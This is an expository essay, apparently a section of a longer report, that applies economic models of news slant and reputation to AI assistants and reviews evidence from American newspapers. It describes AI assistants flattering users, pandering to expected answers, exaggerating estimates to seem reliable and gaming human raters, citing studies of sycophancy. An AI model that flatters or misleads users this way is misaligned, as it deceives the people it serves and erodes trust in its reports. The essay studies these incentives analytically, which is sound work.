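Now let beliefs run evenly from −1 to 1. A monopolist that serves everyone picks a target of 0, with an average squared slant of 0.25, and charges 4.5, the most that readers at the two ends will pay. (The published formula for this price has φ² where the paper's own appendix implies φ, but with φ = 1 the answer is the same.)

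Two newspapers move apart for the same reason as the two assistants that charged a price. Those assistants had to stop at the ends of the line, but a newspaper can slant toward a belief that none of its readers holds. With targets of −1 and 1, each newspaper charges 2 and has half the readers, so it earns 1 for every reader in the market. If the left-hand one moves to −1.5, its share falls to 46 per cent but its price rises to about 2.29, so it earns 1.05. The right-hand one has the same reason to move. At −1.5 and 1.5, each charges 3 and earns 1.5, and neither gains by going further because it would lose too many readers. The average squared slant is about 0.81, more than three times the monopolist's.

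Three quarters of readers would prefer the monopolist's newspaper to either of the competing ones if all three cost the same. A reader would then choose the newspaper whose target is nearest her own belief, and everyone between −0.75 and 0.75 is nearer to the monopolist's target of 0 than to the competitors' targets of −1.5 and 1.5. The competing newspapers choose extreme targets because the distance between them keeps prices up. As Mullainathan and Shleifer point out, we can't infer what readers believe from how slanted their newspapers are.

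| Market | Price | Average squared slant, reading one newspaper | Average squared slant, reading all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational readers, one newspaper | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rational readers, two newspapers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared belief of 1, one newspaper | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared belief of 1, two newspapers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Beliefs from −1 to 1, one newspaper | 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Beliefs from −1 to 1, two newspapers | 3 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

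### Why reading both newspapers helps

The last entry in the table is so small because the newspapers in the model slant by leaving facts out, and opposed newspapers leave out different ones. Suppose there are ten facts about the rent cap, six favourable and four unfavourable. The newspaper that favours the cap prints all six favourable facts and two of the unfavourable ones. Its rival prints all four unfavourable facts and two of the favourable ones. Someone who reads both sees all ten facts and can count how many favour the cap.

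She has to compare the facts in the two newspapers, though, rather than average their reports. When the data are 0.4, the newspapers report 0.95 and −0.55, which average 0.2. Averaging removes the political tilt but leaves her with exactly what the monopolist would have printed, because each newspaper also plays down surprises. If she pools the facts, she recovers the 0.4. She misses something only when the data are below −1.5 or above 1.5, which happens about 13 per cent of the time. Both newspapers then slant the news in the same direction, and she learns only as much as the less slanted one prints.

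If readers share a belief, a second newspaper doesn't make them better informed, because both newspapers leave out the same facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers improve accuracy more than competition does, but only for someone who reads widely.

The 2005 model assumes that truth-seeking readers, who compare newspapers with different slants, are too rare to affect what newspapers print. Xiang and Sarvary (2007), in *News Consumption and Media Bias*, included them as paying customers, citing surveys in which up to 20 per cent of people checked outlets of opposite political leanings against each other. They found that having more of these readers can make newspapers more slanted. If truth-seekers buy both newspapers anyway, the newspapers compete on price only for everyone else, and each gains more from a high price than from a few extra readers, so they move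 further apart politically to keep prices high.

The truth-seekers may still learn more as a result. In this model, two newspapers halfway apart leave a reader of both with an eighth of the error that one slanted newspaper would, and two at opposite extremes leave her with none. Xiang and Sarvary also show that two slanted newspapers could survive even if every reader wanted only the truth, because two honest ones would be identical and competition would drive their price to zero. When gathering enough facts to slant is expensive and truth-seekers are few, one newspaper does well by reporting honestly to them, while the other slants.

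If two honest assistants gave the same answers in the same manner, neither could charge much above cost. Differences in tone, speed or coding skill might help keep honesty profitable by giving users a reason to pay for one honest assistant over another.

### What the results predict for assistants

Nearly everyone would like to be thought clever, and most people in a quarrel believe they are right, whereas opinions on rent control differ. Even two flatmates who want opposite verdicts on the same argument both want to hear "you were right". A company choosing how its assistant should treat users is therefore in the model's case of a shared belief. The model predicts that every assistant will flatter, that more competition will lower the price of the flattery, and that users who ask a second assistant will be flattered again.

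Research findings fit this prediction. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* reports that the 11 AI models Cheng and colleagues tested sided with users in 51 per cent of cases where an online community had unanimously judged them in the wrong. In the 2005 model, though, a monopolist would flatter users just as much.

On politics, where users' beliefs differ, the model predicts that the two companies will choose opposing slants, more extreme than most of their users would like. A user who asked only one assistant would be worse informed than under a monopoly, but one who asked both and compared the facts would be well informed, as in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, where rival companies' biases cancel.

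There is little evidence that the slant of assistants' answers follows local demand. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that companies may face different incentives in different language markets, which is one possible reason a model's political answers vary with the language of the question. But it cites a finding by Weeber and colleagues that preference training in English alone shifts political answers almost uniformly across languages. That looks more like a side effect of training than an attempt to please users in each market.

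A programmer who will run the code an assistant gives her is like the model's rational reader. Her φ is close to zero, so the model predicts that she will get honest answers whether one assistant is available or ten.

### Where assistants differ from newspapers

Mullainathan and Shleifer say that their results depend on newspapers competing on price. If two newspapers are free and earn the same from each reader, both choose a target of 0, just as the two free assistants both chose the middle of the line. The average squared slant falls back to 0.25. If all readers share a belief of 1, however, free newspapers slant toward 1 just as paid ones do, because every reader still prefers that. Free plans therefore weaken the prediction that assistants will polarise, but not the prediction that they will flatter beliefs that users share.

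A newspaper prints one edition for everyone, but an assistant answers each user separately and can often tell what she thinks from how she asks, as with the questions about intermittent fasting. If assistants can do this reliably, each user becomes a market with a single belief, and the model's result for readers who share beliefs applies to her individually. Every company would then slant its answers toward her beliefs, and users who disagree would get conflicting answers from the same product.

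We can extend the example to this case, which the 2005 paper does not cover. If every user gets an assistant whose target is exactly her own belief, the average squared slant is 0.33. That is well below the 0.81 for two opposed newspapers, because no company has a reason to slant its answers further than its user wants. But asking a second such assistant does not reduce the slant, which stays at 0.33, whereas someone who reads both opposed newspapers gets 0.01. This personal slant is also harder for outsiders to notice, because a critic can buy a slanted newspaper but can't see what an assistant tells someone else.

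Users may be able to correct for some of this. In an appendix, Conlon and Schwardmann model two users with opposed beliefs who take advice from a sycophantic AI. Users who know how sycophantic it is discount its advice correctly on average, and the advice still brings their choices closer together. Naive users' choices also converge, but less.

Unlike a newspaper reader, someone using an assistant can ask it what it left out. She can ask for the best case against the rent cap, and a good answer gives her from one source what a careful reader gets from two. This may be the most important advantage assistants have over newspapers, but it depends on the user wanting to know and on the assistant standing by its answer when she objects. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes a study in which chatbots, since superseded, behaved sycophantically in 58 per cent of sampled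 exchanges when users disputed their answers. That figure includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The chatbots were most likely to change a right answer to a wrong one when the objection came with a citation.

A long conversation can also change what the user believes, and with it the beliefs the assistant slants toward. Mullainathan and Shleifer foresaw something similar in newspapers, where the first report of a story may shape the beliefs that later reports slant toward. In a chat, this feedback is much faster. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models repeated exchanges and finds that even a user who updates her beliefs perfectly rationally can grow confident in something false. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, this could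 happen even when the chatbot only selected which truths to mention. The risk was higher than with an impartial chatbot even when the chatbot was sycophantic just a tenth of the time.

The model also can't account for a difference in where newspapers and assistants get their information. Newspapers get theirs from outside their readership, but someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel with a flatmate supplies the information herself. Even an assistant that wasn't trying to please her would have only her side of the story.

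The newspapers in the model cover one question, and χ and φ are the same for every reader. An assistant covers thousands of questions, and χ is presumably lower on those that are hard to check. When χ is one ninth of φ, the report a user likes best is 90 per cent of the way from the data to what the user already believes.

People also choose one assistant for many purposes. Someone who picks an assistant because it writes good code will also bring it her marital problems, and she is unlikely to switch because of its slant on one subject. This gives companies less reason to take extreme positions on any single topic, but it also means they lose few users by being wrong about one.

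### Disagreement without a taste for agreement

Slant disappears from the 2005 model if readers don't care about having their beliefs confirmed. Later work suggests that competition can cause problems even without that preference. Cheng and Reshidi derive sycophancy from a company's wish to look reliable, with no reward for agreement itself. *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2022) leaves out pandering and assumes that readers are rational and firms never mislead them, yet more competition still leads to more disagreement.

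The readers are voters who must approve or reject a new policy, such as a health-care bill. They all care equally about one part of it, the overall quality of care. They also care about two other parts, such as the budget deficit and redistribution, but differ in how much weight they give to each and in which direction. Each news firm has limited space or airtime, so the more it covers one part, the less it can reveal about the others. Each voter picks one firm.

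A single firm has to appeal to everyone and covers only the quality of care. When there are more firms, each serves a narrower group and shifts its coverage toward what that group in particular cares about. With *N* firms, the share of coverage that goes to the common concern is

δ²/(δ² + sin² δ), where δ = π/*N*

Strictly, this is a share of squared emphasis, since the model limits the sum of the squares. The table gives the share for small numbers of firms and the average correlation between two voters' opinions of the policy, which in this model is half the share.

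| Number of firms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the common concern | 100% | 71% | 59% | 55% | 50% |
| Correlation between two voters' opinions | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Most of the change comes with the second and third firms. Each voter is better off as a customer, because she learns more about what matters to her and pays less for it. But she is also affected by how everyone else votes, and their votes now depend less on the part of the policy in which they share an interest with her. Perego and Yuksel show that once there are about 22 voters, each additional firm makes every voter worse off on average, even after counting the lower price. Voters also become less likely to pass a policy that would benefit them all, or to reject one that would harm them all.

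Using several sources does not improve this result as it does in the 2005 model. When Perego and Yuksel let people divide a fixed amount of time among firms, a monopoly still served voters better than perfect competition did, because people chose the mix that suited them. Competition serves voters better only if it also makes people much better informed in total.

Assistants might do that. They have no page limit, and a user can learn more about a health-care bill in twenty minutes of questions than from most newspapers. But her attention is limited, and she chooses the questions. A voter who asks only about the deficit will hear mainly about the deficit, even from an honest assistant. Free plans don't remove the problem, because the prices in the model can represent the advertising people put up with.

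The two models therefore call for different remedies. An assistant could stop flattering its users and still leave them with little common information. It might help if the assistant briefly mentioned the parts of a policy that affect everyone, whatever the user asked. But some users would find this annoying, and a rival could win them over by leaving it out.

*Manufactured Ignorance* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, also without assuming biased readers. In its model, people want to learn about the world and about what their neighbours think. Outlets make their reporting less informative to make their products harder to substitute for one another, which weakens price competition. This seems less likely among assistants as long as users compare them on skill, since a company that made its model worse at tax questions would risk making it look worse at everything.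 It is more plausible on subjects where users can't tell a vague answer from a careful one.

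## Pandering to look reliable: three reputation models

A company can gain by telling users what they expect to hear, even if every user wants only the truth. This can happen when users don't know which sources are reliable and have to judge them by their answers. Economists have modelled this problem in several ways, and the models make different predictions about the direction in which a company will slant its answers. Unlike the 2005 model of a market for news, none of them assumes that people like having their beliefs confirmed.

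### Why agreement looks like competence

If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who considers this very unlikely will probably think less of the newspaper. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, use this example to show that such a reader need not be biased. Inaccurate sources contradict the truth more often than accurate ones, so someone with good grounds for a belief should expect inaccurate sources to contradict her more often too. A report that contradicts her belief is therefore some evidence that the source is inaccurate. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, people rated studies of the death penalty as better done when the findings agreed with their own views. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that this result fits rational readers just as well as it fits the explanation many writers give, that people like having their views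 confirmed.

In this model, a question has two possible answers. A good source always knows and reports the truth, while a weaker one has imperfect evidence and can report either answer. Users can't tell the two apart, and a source earns more in future if users think it is more likely to be good.

Suppose the tenant asks an assistant whether her landlord may raise the rent during her lease. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the answer is no (answer A) and a 20 per cent chance that it is yes (answer B). Half of all assistants are good, and the other half have evidence that points to the right answer 90 per cent of the time.

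If every assistant reports its evidence truthfully, a good one says A with probability 0.80 and a weaker one with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The tenant's trust, meaning the probability she gives to the assistant being good, is then

after A: 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.74) = 0.52

after B: 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.26) = 0.43

A weaker assistant whose evidence points to B will look more reliable if it says A, although B is right in 69 per cent of such cases. If nobody checks, the assistant's company gains by having it say A.

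The company doesn't gain by doing this every time, at least if the tenant understands the incentive. If weaker assistants always said A, only good ones would ever say B, and B would become the more impressive answer. In equilibrium, both kinds say A equally often. Weaker assistants say A in 23 per cent of the cases where their evidence points to B, which brings their overall rate of saying A to 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.23 = 0.80, the same as for good assistants. Trust is then 0.5 after either answer.

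Pandering lowers a weaker assistant's overall accuracy only slightly, from 90 to 88 per cent. But when B is the truth, its accuracy falls from 90 to 69 per cent. The extra errors therefore affect users who expected the wrong answer and most needed a correction.

Weaker assistants pander more when the tenant's belief is stronger. They misreport 5 per cent of their evidence for B if she is 60 per cent sure of A, and 41 per cent if she is 89 per cent sure. When nobody checks, these figures don't depend on how common good assistants are.

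Naive users fare worse. We can extend the example to a tenant who assumes that every answer is truthful. Her trust stays at 0.52 after A and 0.43 after B, no matter how often weaker assistants pander. The companies that make those assistants then gain by having them always say A, so the assistants are right only when she already was.

### How much checking it takes

Now suppose the tenant sometimes learns the truth afterwards, with the same probability whatever the assistant said. If she learns the answer was wrong, she knows the assistant is a weaker one and her trust falls to zero. If she learns it was right, her trust is 0.53.

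Consider again a weaker assistant whose evidence points to B. If the tenant will check, saying B earns an average trust of 0.69 × 0.53 = 0.36, and saying A earns 0.31 × 0.53 = 0.16. Truth is ahead by 0.20. If she won't check, pandering is ahead by about 0.085. With a probability *c* of a check, truth pays when

0.20*c* > 0.085(1 − *c*)

which holds when *c* is above about 30 per cent. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove the general result. Above some rate of checking, every source reports truthfully, and below it, more checking means less bias.

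The 30 per cent threshold in this example assumes that future profit rises in proportion to trust and that the company starts from the same 80 per cent belief as the tenant. If the company started from even odds, it would have more confidence in evidence for B, and the threshold would fall to 17 per cent. If only one assistant in ten were good, the threshold would rise to about 40 per cent.

Forecasting gives some support for the general result, since people can soon see whether a forecast was right. In the studies that Gentzkow and Shapiro review, it rains about 20 per cent of the time when forecasters give a 20 per cent chance of rain. They also analysed New York Times sports editors' picks from 1994 to 2000 and found no overall favouritism toward the city's football teams, although local readers would presumably have liked some. Other researchers found that forecasts of company earnings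 become less biased as the announcement approaches. This evidence is weaker than the rest because analysts may have other reasons to flatter the firms they cover.

Everyone who reads a newspaper sees the same report, so readers who check it also protect those who don't. It therefore makes no difference in this example whether all readers check 30 per cent of the time or 30 per cent of readers check everything. But an assistant answers each user separately, so a company that could tell which users check might give honest answers only to them.

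### Rivals as checkers

Competition helps in this model because rivals expose errors. After one firm reports a story, the others learn the truth and publish follow-ups, which they keep honest to protect their own reputations. The more firms there are, the more likely a reader is to see at least one follow-up, and with enough firms the bias disappears. Suppose the tenant would find out the truth on her own 10 per cent of the time. A 22 per cent chance of seeing a rival's correction would then raise her chance of learning the truth to about 30 per cent, enough to make telling the truth the better strategy. In the 2005 model, by contrast, extra newspapers serving readers with a shared belief lowered the price but not the bias.

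The benefit disappears if one owner controls all the outlets and they share the same quality. A follow-up that contradicted the first report would prove that all of them were of the weaker kind, so each one confirms the first report whether or not it is true, and adding more outlets provides no extra check. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that this result depends on the shared quality. If the outlets differed in quality, the owner might let one correct another.

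A second opinion from another AI product is similarly worth little if both products run on the same underlying model, though the cause would be shared errors rather than an owner's decision. Even a separately built assistant has only imperfect evidence of its own, whereas the follow-up firms in the reputation model know the truth. If the tenant reveals that she expects A, the second assistant's company has the same reason to pander as the first one did. She would do better to ask without hinting at the answer she expects.

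Rivalry can also work against honesty, because companies may gain from damaging a competitor's reputation as well as from building their own. This gives them a reason to look for a competitor's errors if they can prove them at some cost, and to invent errors if users can't verify the accusation.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also consider two firms in a market where users hold opposite beliefs. Each firm may attract one group and slant toward it, both firms may serve the two groups evenly and report honestly, or one honest firm may serve everyone. A firm with equal numbers on each side gains nothing from slanting, because an answer that impresses half its users makes the other half doubt the firm. General assistants have such mixed audiences, which would encourage honesty if every user received the same answer.

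### When boldness looks like competence

Cheng and Reshidi reach a different result by letting the answer be any number. In their setup, a company advertises how reliable its model is, but the model may be less reliable on the user's topic. The company wants her to believe that the model is as reliable on that topic as advertised. Before she asks anything, the company fixes a rule for turning the weaker model's estimates into answers. She knows the rule but not whether her answer comes from a weaker model.

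A reliable model has strong evidence, so its honest answers can be far from what the user expected. A weaker model should give its evidence less weight and stay closer to the prior, the starting point it shares with the user. In the paper's illustration, a model as good as advertised gives its evidence a weight of 97 per cent, while the weaker model gives its evidence 30 per cent. The better model's honest answers are then spread about 1.8 times as widely around the prior. Bold answers are therefore a sign of reliability, so a company that wants to look reliable exaggerates its model's answers.

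Suppose the tenant expects rents to fall by 10 per cent, and the model's best estimate is a rise of 2 per cent, which is 12 points higher. If she never checks, the company does best by always multiplying the gap between her expectation and the model's estimate by 1.8, so the model tells her rents will rise by about 12 per cent. The weaker model's answers then have the same spread as the better model's, and she can learn nothing about quality from them.

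Checking at a constant rate reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. If she checks a quarter of all answers, the model multiplies the distance by 1.19 and gives an answer of about a 4.3 per cent rise. Even if she checks every answer, it multiplies the distance by 1.06. Some exaggeration remains because the first small step away from the truth adds almost nothing to the error a check would reveal, but makes the answers look more like those of a better model.

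The two models disagree because accuracy affects a source's answers differently in each. When only A and B are possible and A is more likely, an accurate source says A more often than an honest but weaker one, so a source that wants to look reliable panders by leaning towards A. When the answer is a number, an accurate source's answers are further from what people expect, so the same motive leads a source to exaggerate.

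### Checking the answers that surprise

Cheng and Reshidi derive sycophancy by changing when users check answers. Suppose the tenant accepts an answer close to what she expected but checks a surprising one. Each check harms a weaker model's reputation on average, because even its honest answers tend to be further from the truth. The company can avoid some checks by moving answers toward what she already expects.

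In the paper's example, the chance of a check rises from zero for an answer that matches the user's expectation to a quarter for a very surprising one. The company's best rule then moves about 85 per cent of the model's estimates toward that expectation and exaggerates the rest, which are the most surprising. It exaggerates these because the chance of a check has levelled off, so moving them slightly closer to the expectation would not make a check less likely. A user who checked a quarter of all answers regardless of content would always get exaggerated answers.

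People do seem to check in roughly this way. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 AI users in the United States and found that most check answers at least some of the time, depending on factors such as the topic and the stakes. One of eight people interviewed for the study took a high confidence label to mean that the system had already checked the answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, list conflict with prior knowledge among the features of an answer that can prompt doubt. But there is little direct evidence. All 18 studies in their review examine whether people rely on AI answers, but six examine checking and only two examine doubt. None varies the subject of the question, so we don't know how much more people check on one topic than on another.

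It is also not obvious that users should check surprising answers. In Cheng and Reshidi's setting, a surprising answer is more likely to come from a good model, so a user who only wants an accurate estimate has less reason to check it. Checking makes sense if the stakes rise fast enough as answers become more surprising. For example, an employee whose boss blames her for mistakes only when she has departed from the usual practice would reasonably check any advice to depart from it.

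In the example with answers A and B, this habit defeats the purpose of checking. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that both answers are checked at equal rates. If the tenant instead checks only B, the unwelcome answer, pandering is always the better strategy, however often she checks, because saying A is safe. If she checks only A, the answer she was hoping for, telling the truth becomes the better strategy once she checks about 24 per cent of the time. On yes-or-no questions, users should therefore be more suspicious of good news. This advice may not apply to estimates, where less scrutiny of surprising answers would presumably encourage exaggeration.

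Cheng and Reshidi's model also predicts that sycophancy varies by topic. It declines when the AI is almost as good on a topic as advertised, because the company has little to hide. It also declines when the AI has almost no information about the topic, because its honest estimates all lie close to the prior and the company has to spread them out to make the AI look informed. Sycophancy should therefore be most common on topics where the AI is useful but falls well short of its best.

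Advertising better performance makes sycophancy more common if performance on the user's topic stays the same. A company that advertises outstanding results in mathematics raises the standard for its tax advice, so users learn more when a check finds an error there. The gap between advertised performance and performance on the topic isn't enough to predict how common sycophancy will be. Lowering the model's reliability on the topic also widens the gap, but eventually makes sycophancy less common.

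When advertised reliability is very high, the model also predicts that answers will move furthest on topics where the evidence leaves a lot of uncertainty relative to how much honest answers vary. Cheng and Reshidi cite a finding by Çelebi and colleagues that AI models adopt a user's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. This fits the prediction, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that raters catch arithmetic mistakes more easily during training.

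### Choosing between two chatbots

During training, and on sites such as Chatbot Arena, people compare two answers and pick one. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models this as a judge choosing between an expert, who knows the truth, and a quack, who knows nothing. Both want only to be picked. For chatbots, the expert is a system with access to the source or tool it needs, the quack is a system without it, and the judge is a human rater. Neither system has to plan how to get picked, because training reinforces whatever answers raters pick.

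Suppose the question is how much rents will change, and every figure from a fall of 10 per cent to a rise of 10 per cent is equally likely. The rater has a hunch that is within 5 points of the truth, so she can rule out any answer more than 5 points from her hunch. She never rules out the expert's answer. If she rules out the quack's, she knows which system to pick. If she can't rule out either, and the quack's answers are spread as evenly as the expert's, she has no reason to favour one system over the other.

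How she breaks these ties determines whether pandering works. If the quack says "no change", the answer passes the test half the time, but "up 10 per cent" passes only a quarter of the time. If she tossed a coin to break ties, "no change" would win 25 per cent of comparisons and "up 10 per cent" would win 12.5 per cent, so the quack would do best by always saying "no change".

She can remove this advantage by favouring the more extreme answer, the one less likely beforehand to look plausible. Suppose that when both answers pass, she picks the quack's "no change" 42 per cent of the time and its "up 10 per cent" 83 per cent of the time. The quack then wins about 21 per cent of comparisons whichever answer it gives, because 0.5 × 0.42 and 0.25 × 0.83 are both about 0.21. If she sets the odds for every other figure in the same way, the quack gains nothing from pandering.

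The expert does best by telling the truth, because the true figure always passes and a false one might fail. The rater picks the expert 79 per cent of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic show that no other procedure, including a longer debate, would do better. If her hunch were accurate to within 2.5 points, she would pick the expert 89 per cent of the time. The rule applies only to ties, so she never has to reward an answer she finds less credible.

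In several variations of the model the expert stays truthful but the quack panders:

- If true answers cluster tightly enough around the middle, the quack stops giving extreme ones.
- If one system has a better reputation, it plays safe when it is the quack. Suppose the rater thinks it twice as likely as its rival to be the expert. It then stays between a fall of 5 per cent and a rise of 5 per cent, while the rival still uses the full range.
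- If the rater's hunch makes some answers less likely without ruling any out, the quack gives every answer but favours moderate ones.

The second case suggests that when an established assistant lacks the information it needs, it would make safer, more agreeable errors than a newcomer. Researchers could test this by comparing how raters judge answers when they know which company's model wrote them and when they don't.

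The Chatbot Arena voters in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data favoured the more agreeable answer, which seems to be roughly the opposite of what the model requires. If raters break ties toward the answer they expected, they reward pandering even more than if they broke ties at random. But the preference was much weaker among Community Alignment's annotators, which suggests that it isn't inevitable. A company could ask its raters to prefer the less expected of two answers that seem equally credible, though the raters would have to be honest about which answers they found equally credible.

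The proof that experts stay truthful also assumes that the better-informed system has all the evidence the other one has. Chatbots from different companies usually have partly separate evidence, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

### Which assumptions fit AI assistants

The table compares the basic version of each model.

| | Gentzkow and Shapiro | Cheng and Reshidi | Hörner and Onuchic |
|---|---|---|---|
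| Possible answers | Two | Any number | Any number within a range |
| When the source chooses | After seeing its evidence | In advance, by a rule users know | After seeing its evidence, if it has any |
| Who checks | Users or rival firms, at the same rate for every answer | Users, at a constant rate or more often after a surprise | A rater who compares both answers with her own knowledge |
| How weaker sources bend answers | Toward the user's belief | Away from it, or often toward it if surprises attract enough extra checks | Neither way |

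Many requests for advice are close to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tenant should wait a year or whether she was wrong to shout at her flatmate. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model fits these fairly well. But an assistant can usually hedge, and the strength of its recommendation is more like a number than a choice between two options. So for most answers, the direction of the bias probably depends on when users check.

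Cheng and Reshidi assume that the company chooses a rule in advance, which is realistic because companies set most of an assistant's behaviour in training. Their assumption that users know the rule is less realistic, because most users have no way to learn how a company has trained its model. The example of the naive tenant shows how much this can matter.

Hörner and Onuchic's model fits training and public comparison sites better than everyday use, where a person normally sees one answer. They find that when there is only one speaker, a quack sometimes gives extreme answers too often, because a bold claim that passes the judge's test is better evidence of expertise. This behavior is closer to the exaggeration Cheng and Reshidi describe than to pandering.

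All three models also assume that a company loses business when it is wrong or looks wrong. If the tenant keeps using her assistant for its other skills, her checks give the company little incentive to answer housing questions accurately, although they still protect her from acting on a mistake.

Reputation could explain some of the observed sycophancy, but the reputation models don't show how much. Neither of the 2026 papers tests its predictions on data. An experiment could train copies of one AI model on feedback from two groups of users, one that checks answers at random and one that checks only surprising answers. If reputation works as Cheng and Reshidi describe, the copies trained on the second group's feedback should become more sycophantic, even if neither group rewards agreement. Independent tests of reliability on particular topics would address the cause more directly, because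 users who already know how good a model is on tax or housing law don't have to judge it by whether its answers sound right.

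## What newspapers and television show about slant and competition

The 2005 model of a market for news and the reputation models both predict that newspapers will slant toward what their readers believe, but they differ on whether competition reduces that slant. Economists have tested these ideas on more than a century of newspapers and several decades of television. Nearly all of the evidence concerns political slant. Newspapers don't tell individual readers that they behaved well, so their history is a better guide to politically slanted AI assistants than to flattering ones.

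### How American newspapers became less partisan

For most of the nineteenth century, American newspapers openly supported a party. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) compiled the declared affiliations of daily papers in 152 large cities. In 1870, only 11 per cent called themselves independent. By 1920, 62 per cent did, or 40 per cent not counting papers with labels such as "independent-Republican". The independents' share of circulation rose from 26 to 73 per cent.

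A newspaper can call itself independent and still be biased, so the study also looked at what newspapers printed. It compared how 17 newspapers covered each of two scandals, fifty years apart, that embarrassed Republican administrations. In the Crédit Mobilier affair of 1872, a newly revealed letter suggested that a congressman had bribed colleagues with shares in a railway construction company. Of the eight papers that supported the Republican president, four only alluded to the letter in the first weeks, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. Their articles used "lie" or a synonym an average of 1.6 times in the first two paragraphs, compared with 0.3 times in papers that opposed the president.

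When the Teapot Dome scandal over oil leases broke in 1922, this kind of language had almost disappeared from news stories, but some papers still suppressed news. Three Republican papers printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks, though by then most people in cities could read about them in an independent paper.

Gentzkow and colleagues argue that bias had become too expensive. Suppose a newspaper has a story that would embarrass its party. Printing it would attract *C* extra readers, each of whom brings in *a* in advertising and costs *c* in paper and ink. Suppressing it is worth *B* to the owner, either as a favour from politicians or as personal satisfaction. The newspaper prints the story if

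*C*(*a* − *c*) > *B*

In a made-up example, a story that attracts 5,000 extra readers worth half a cent each brings in $25, so a favour worth $100 is enough to persuade the newspaper not to print it. If the story attracts 50,000 extra readers worth a cent each, it brings in $500, and the newspaper turns down the favour and prints it.

The left-hand side of this inequality grew enormously. The real price of newsprint fell to a fifth of its 1870 level by 1910, and subscriptions rose from 2.6 million in 1870 to 33 million in 1920. Advertising grew from half of newspapers' income in 1880 to 64 per cent in 1910. Independent papers also gained a larger share of circulation in cities that grew faster. A doubling of a city's population went with a gain of 6 or 7 percentage points, which would explain about a third of the total increase in their share. Because costs, circulation, advertising and the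 number of newspapers all changed together, the study can't show which mattered most.

Much of the growth in independent newspapers came from new firms. Between 1870 and 1910, nearly three independent papers started up for every existing paper that became independent, net of independent papers that took up a party affiliation.

This history is good evidence that large markets weaken bias that comes from owners and politicians, but weaker evidence about bias that readers want. A newspaper that drops its party affiliation because it needs customers from both sides is still giving customers what they want, much as the monopolist in the 2005 model slants toward the middle because it serves everyone.

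### Measuring slant by a newspaper's phrases

Testing whether newspapers cater to their readers' politics requires a measure of slant that works for hundreds of papers. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured slant by comparing newspapers' language with that of politicians. In Congress in 2005, Republicans called the federal tax on inheritances the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The Washington Post used "estate tax" almost 14 times as often as "death tax", while in the more conservative Washington Times the ratio was only 1.3.

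The full measure has three steps:

1. A program picks 1,000 phrases of two or three words that the two parties used most unequally, leaving out phrases that are too rare or too common in newspapers to be useful.
2. For each phrase, it estimates how usage varies with the politics of a member's constituency, measured by George W. Bush's share of the vote in 2004.
3. It gives each newspaper the score that best fits the newspaper's own use of the phrases.

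A newspaper with a score of 0.47, which was about the average, uses language similar to that of a member of Congress whose constituency gave Bush 47 per cent of the vote. The score compares newspapers with one another and with politicians, but does not measure whether their reporting is true.

Gentzkow and Shapiro scored the slant of 433 dailies, which together had 74 per cent of US daily circulation. Newspapers with a more Republican slant sold relatively better in more Republican neighbourhoods, even within the same local market. Newspapers in more Republican markets also had a more Republican slant. Readers' politics explained about 20 per cent of the variation in slant, while owners explained about 4 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Papers with the same owner tended to have similar scores, but mainly because chains own papers in similar places. After the study accounted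 for readers' politics and the state, the correlation between these papers' scores fell from 0.29 to 0.09.

The 20 per cent figure may understate the role of readers' politics, because the scores are rough. When the program scored members of Congress, whose constituencies' votes we know, it captured only 37 per cent of the variation. If the rest is noise and newspapers' scores are equally noisy, readers' politics account for about half of the real differences in slant between newspapers.

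Newspapers might also have made their readers more Republican or Democratic, which would produce the same pattern. To check this, the study predicted each area's politics from how often people there went to church, which a newspaper's slant is unlikely to affect. The estimated effect of readers' politics on slant hardly changed.

Most newspapers seem to have been close to their most profitable slant. Their average slant score was 0.47, and the model estimated that an average of 0.46 would maximise profit. A newspaper that moved one standard deviation away from its best position would lose about 18 per cent of its profit before fixed costs, although that estimate is imprecise.

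These results fit the 2005 model and the reputation models equally well. They also provide little evidence about competition, because only a few of the newspapers had a rival in the same city.

### Rivals in the same town

In 1924, hundreds of American towns still had more than one daily paper, and most papers had a current or past party affiliation. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (*Competition and Ideological Diversity*, 2014) used data on 1,338 newspapers from this period to study how the papers responded to one another.

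If local tastes were all that mattered, a town's second newspaper would usually share the politics of the first, but competition within the town cancelled this tendency almost completely. The second paper was Republican 48 per cent of the time where the first was Democratic, and 51 per cent where the first was Republican. Because Republican towns attract Republican papers, these similar figures could hide an effort to be different. To see the effect of local tastes without competition, the study paired each town with another of similar size in the same state, 100 to 400 kilometres away. Such towns tend to vote alike, but their newspapers are too far apart to compete. Where the first paper in one town was Democratic, the second paper in the paired town was Republican only 31 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent where the first was Republican.

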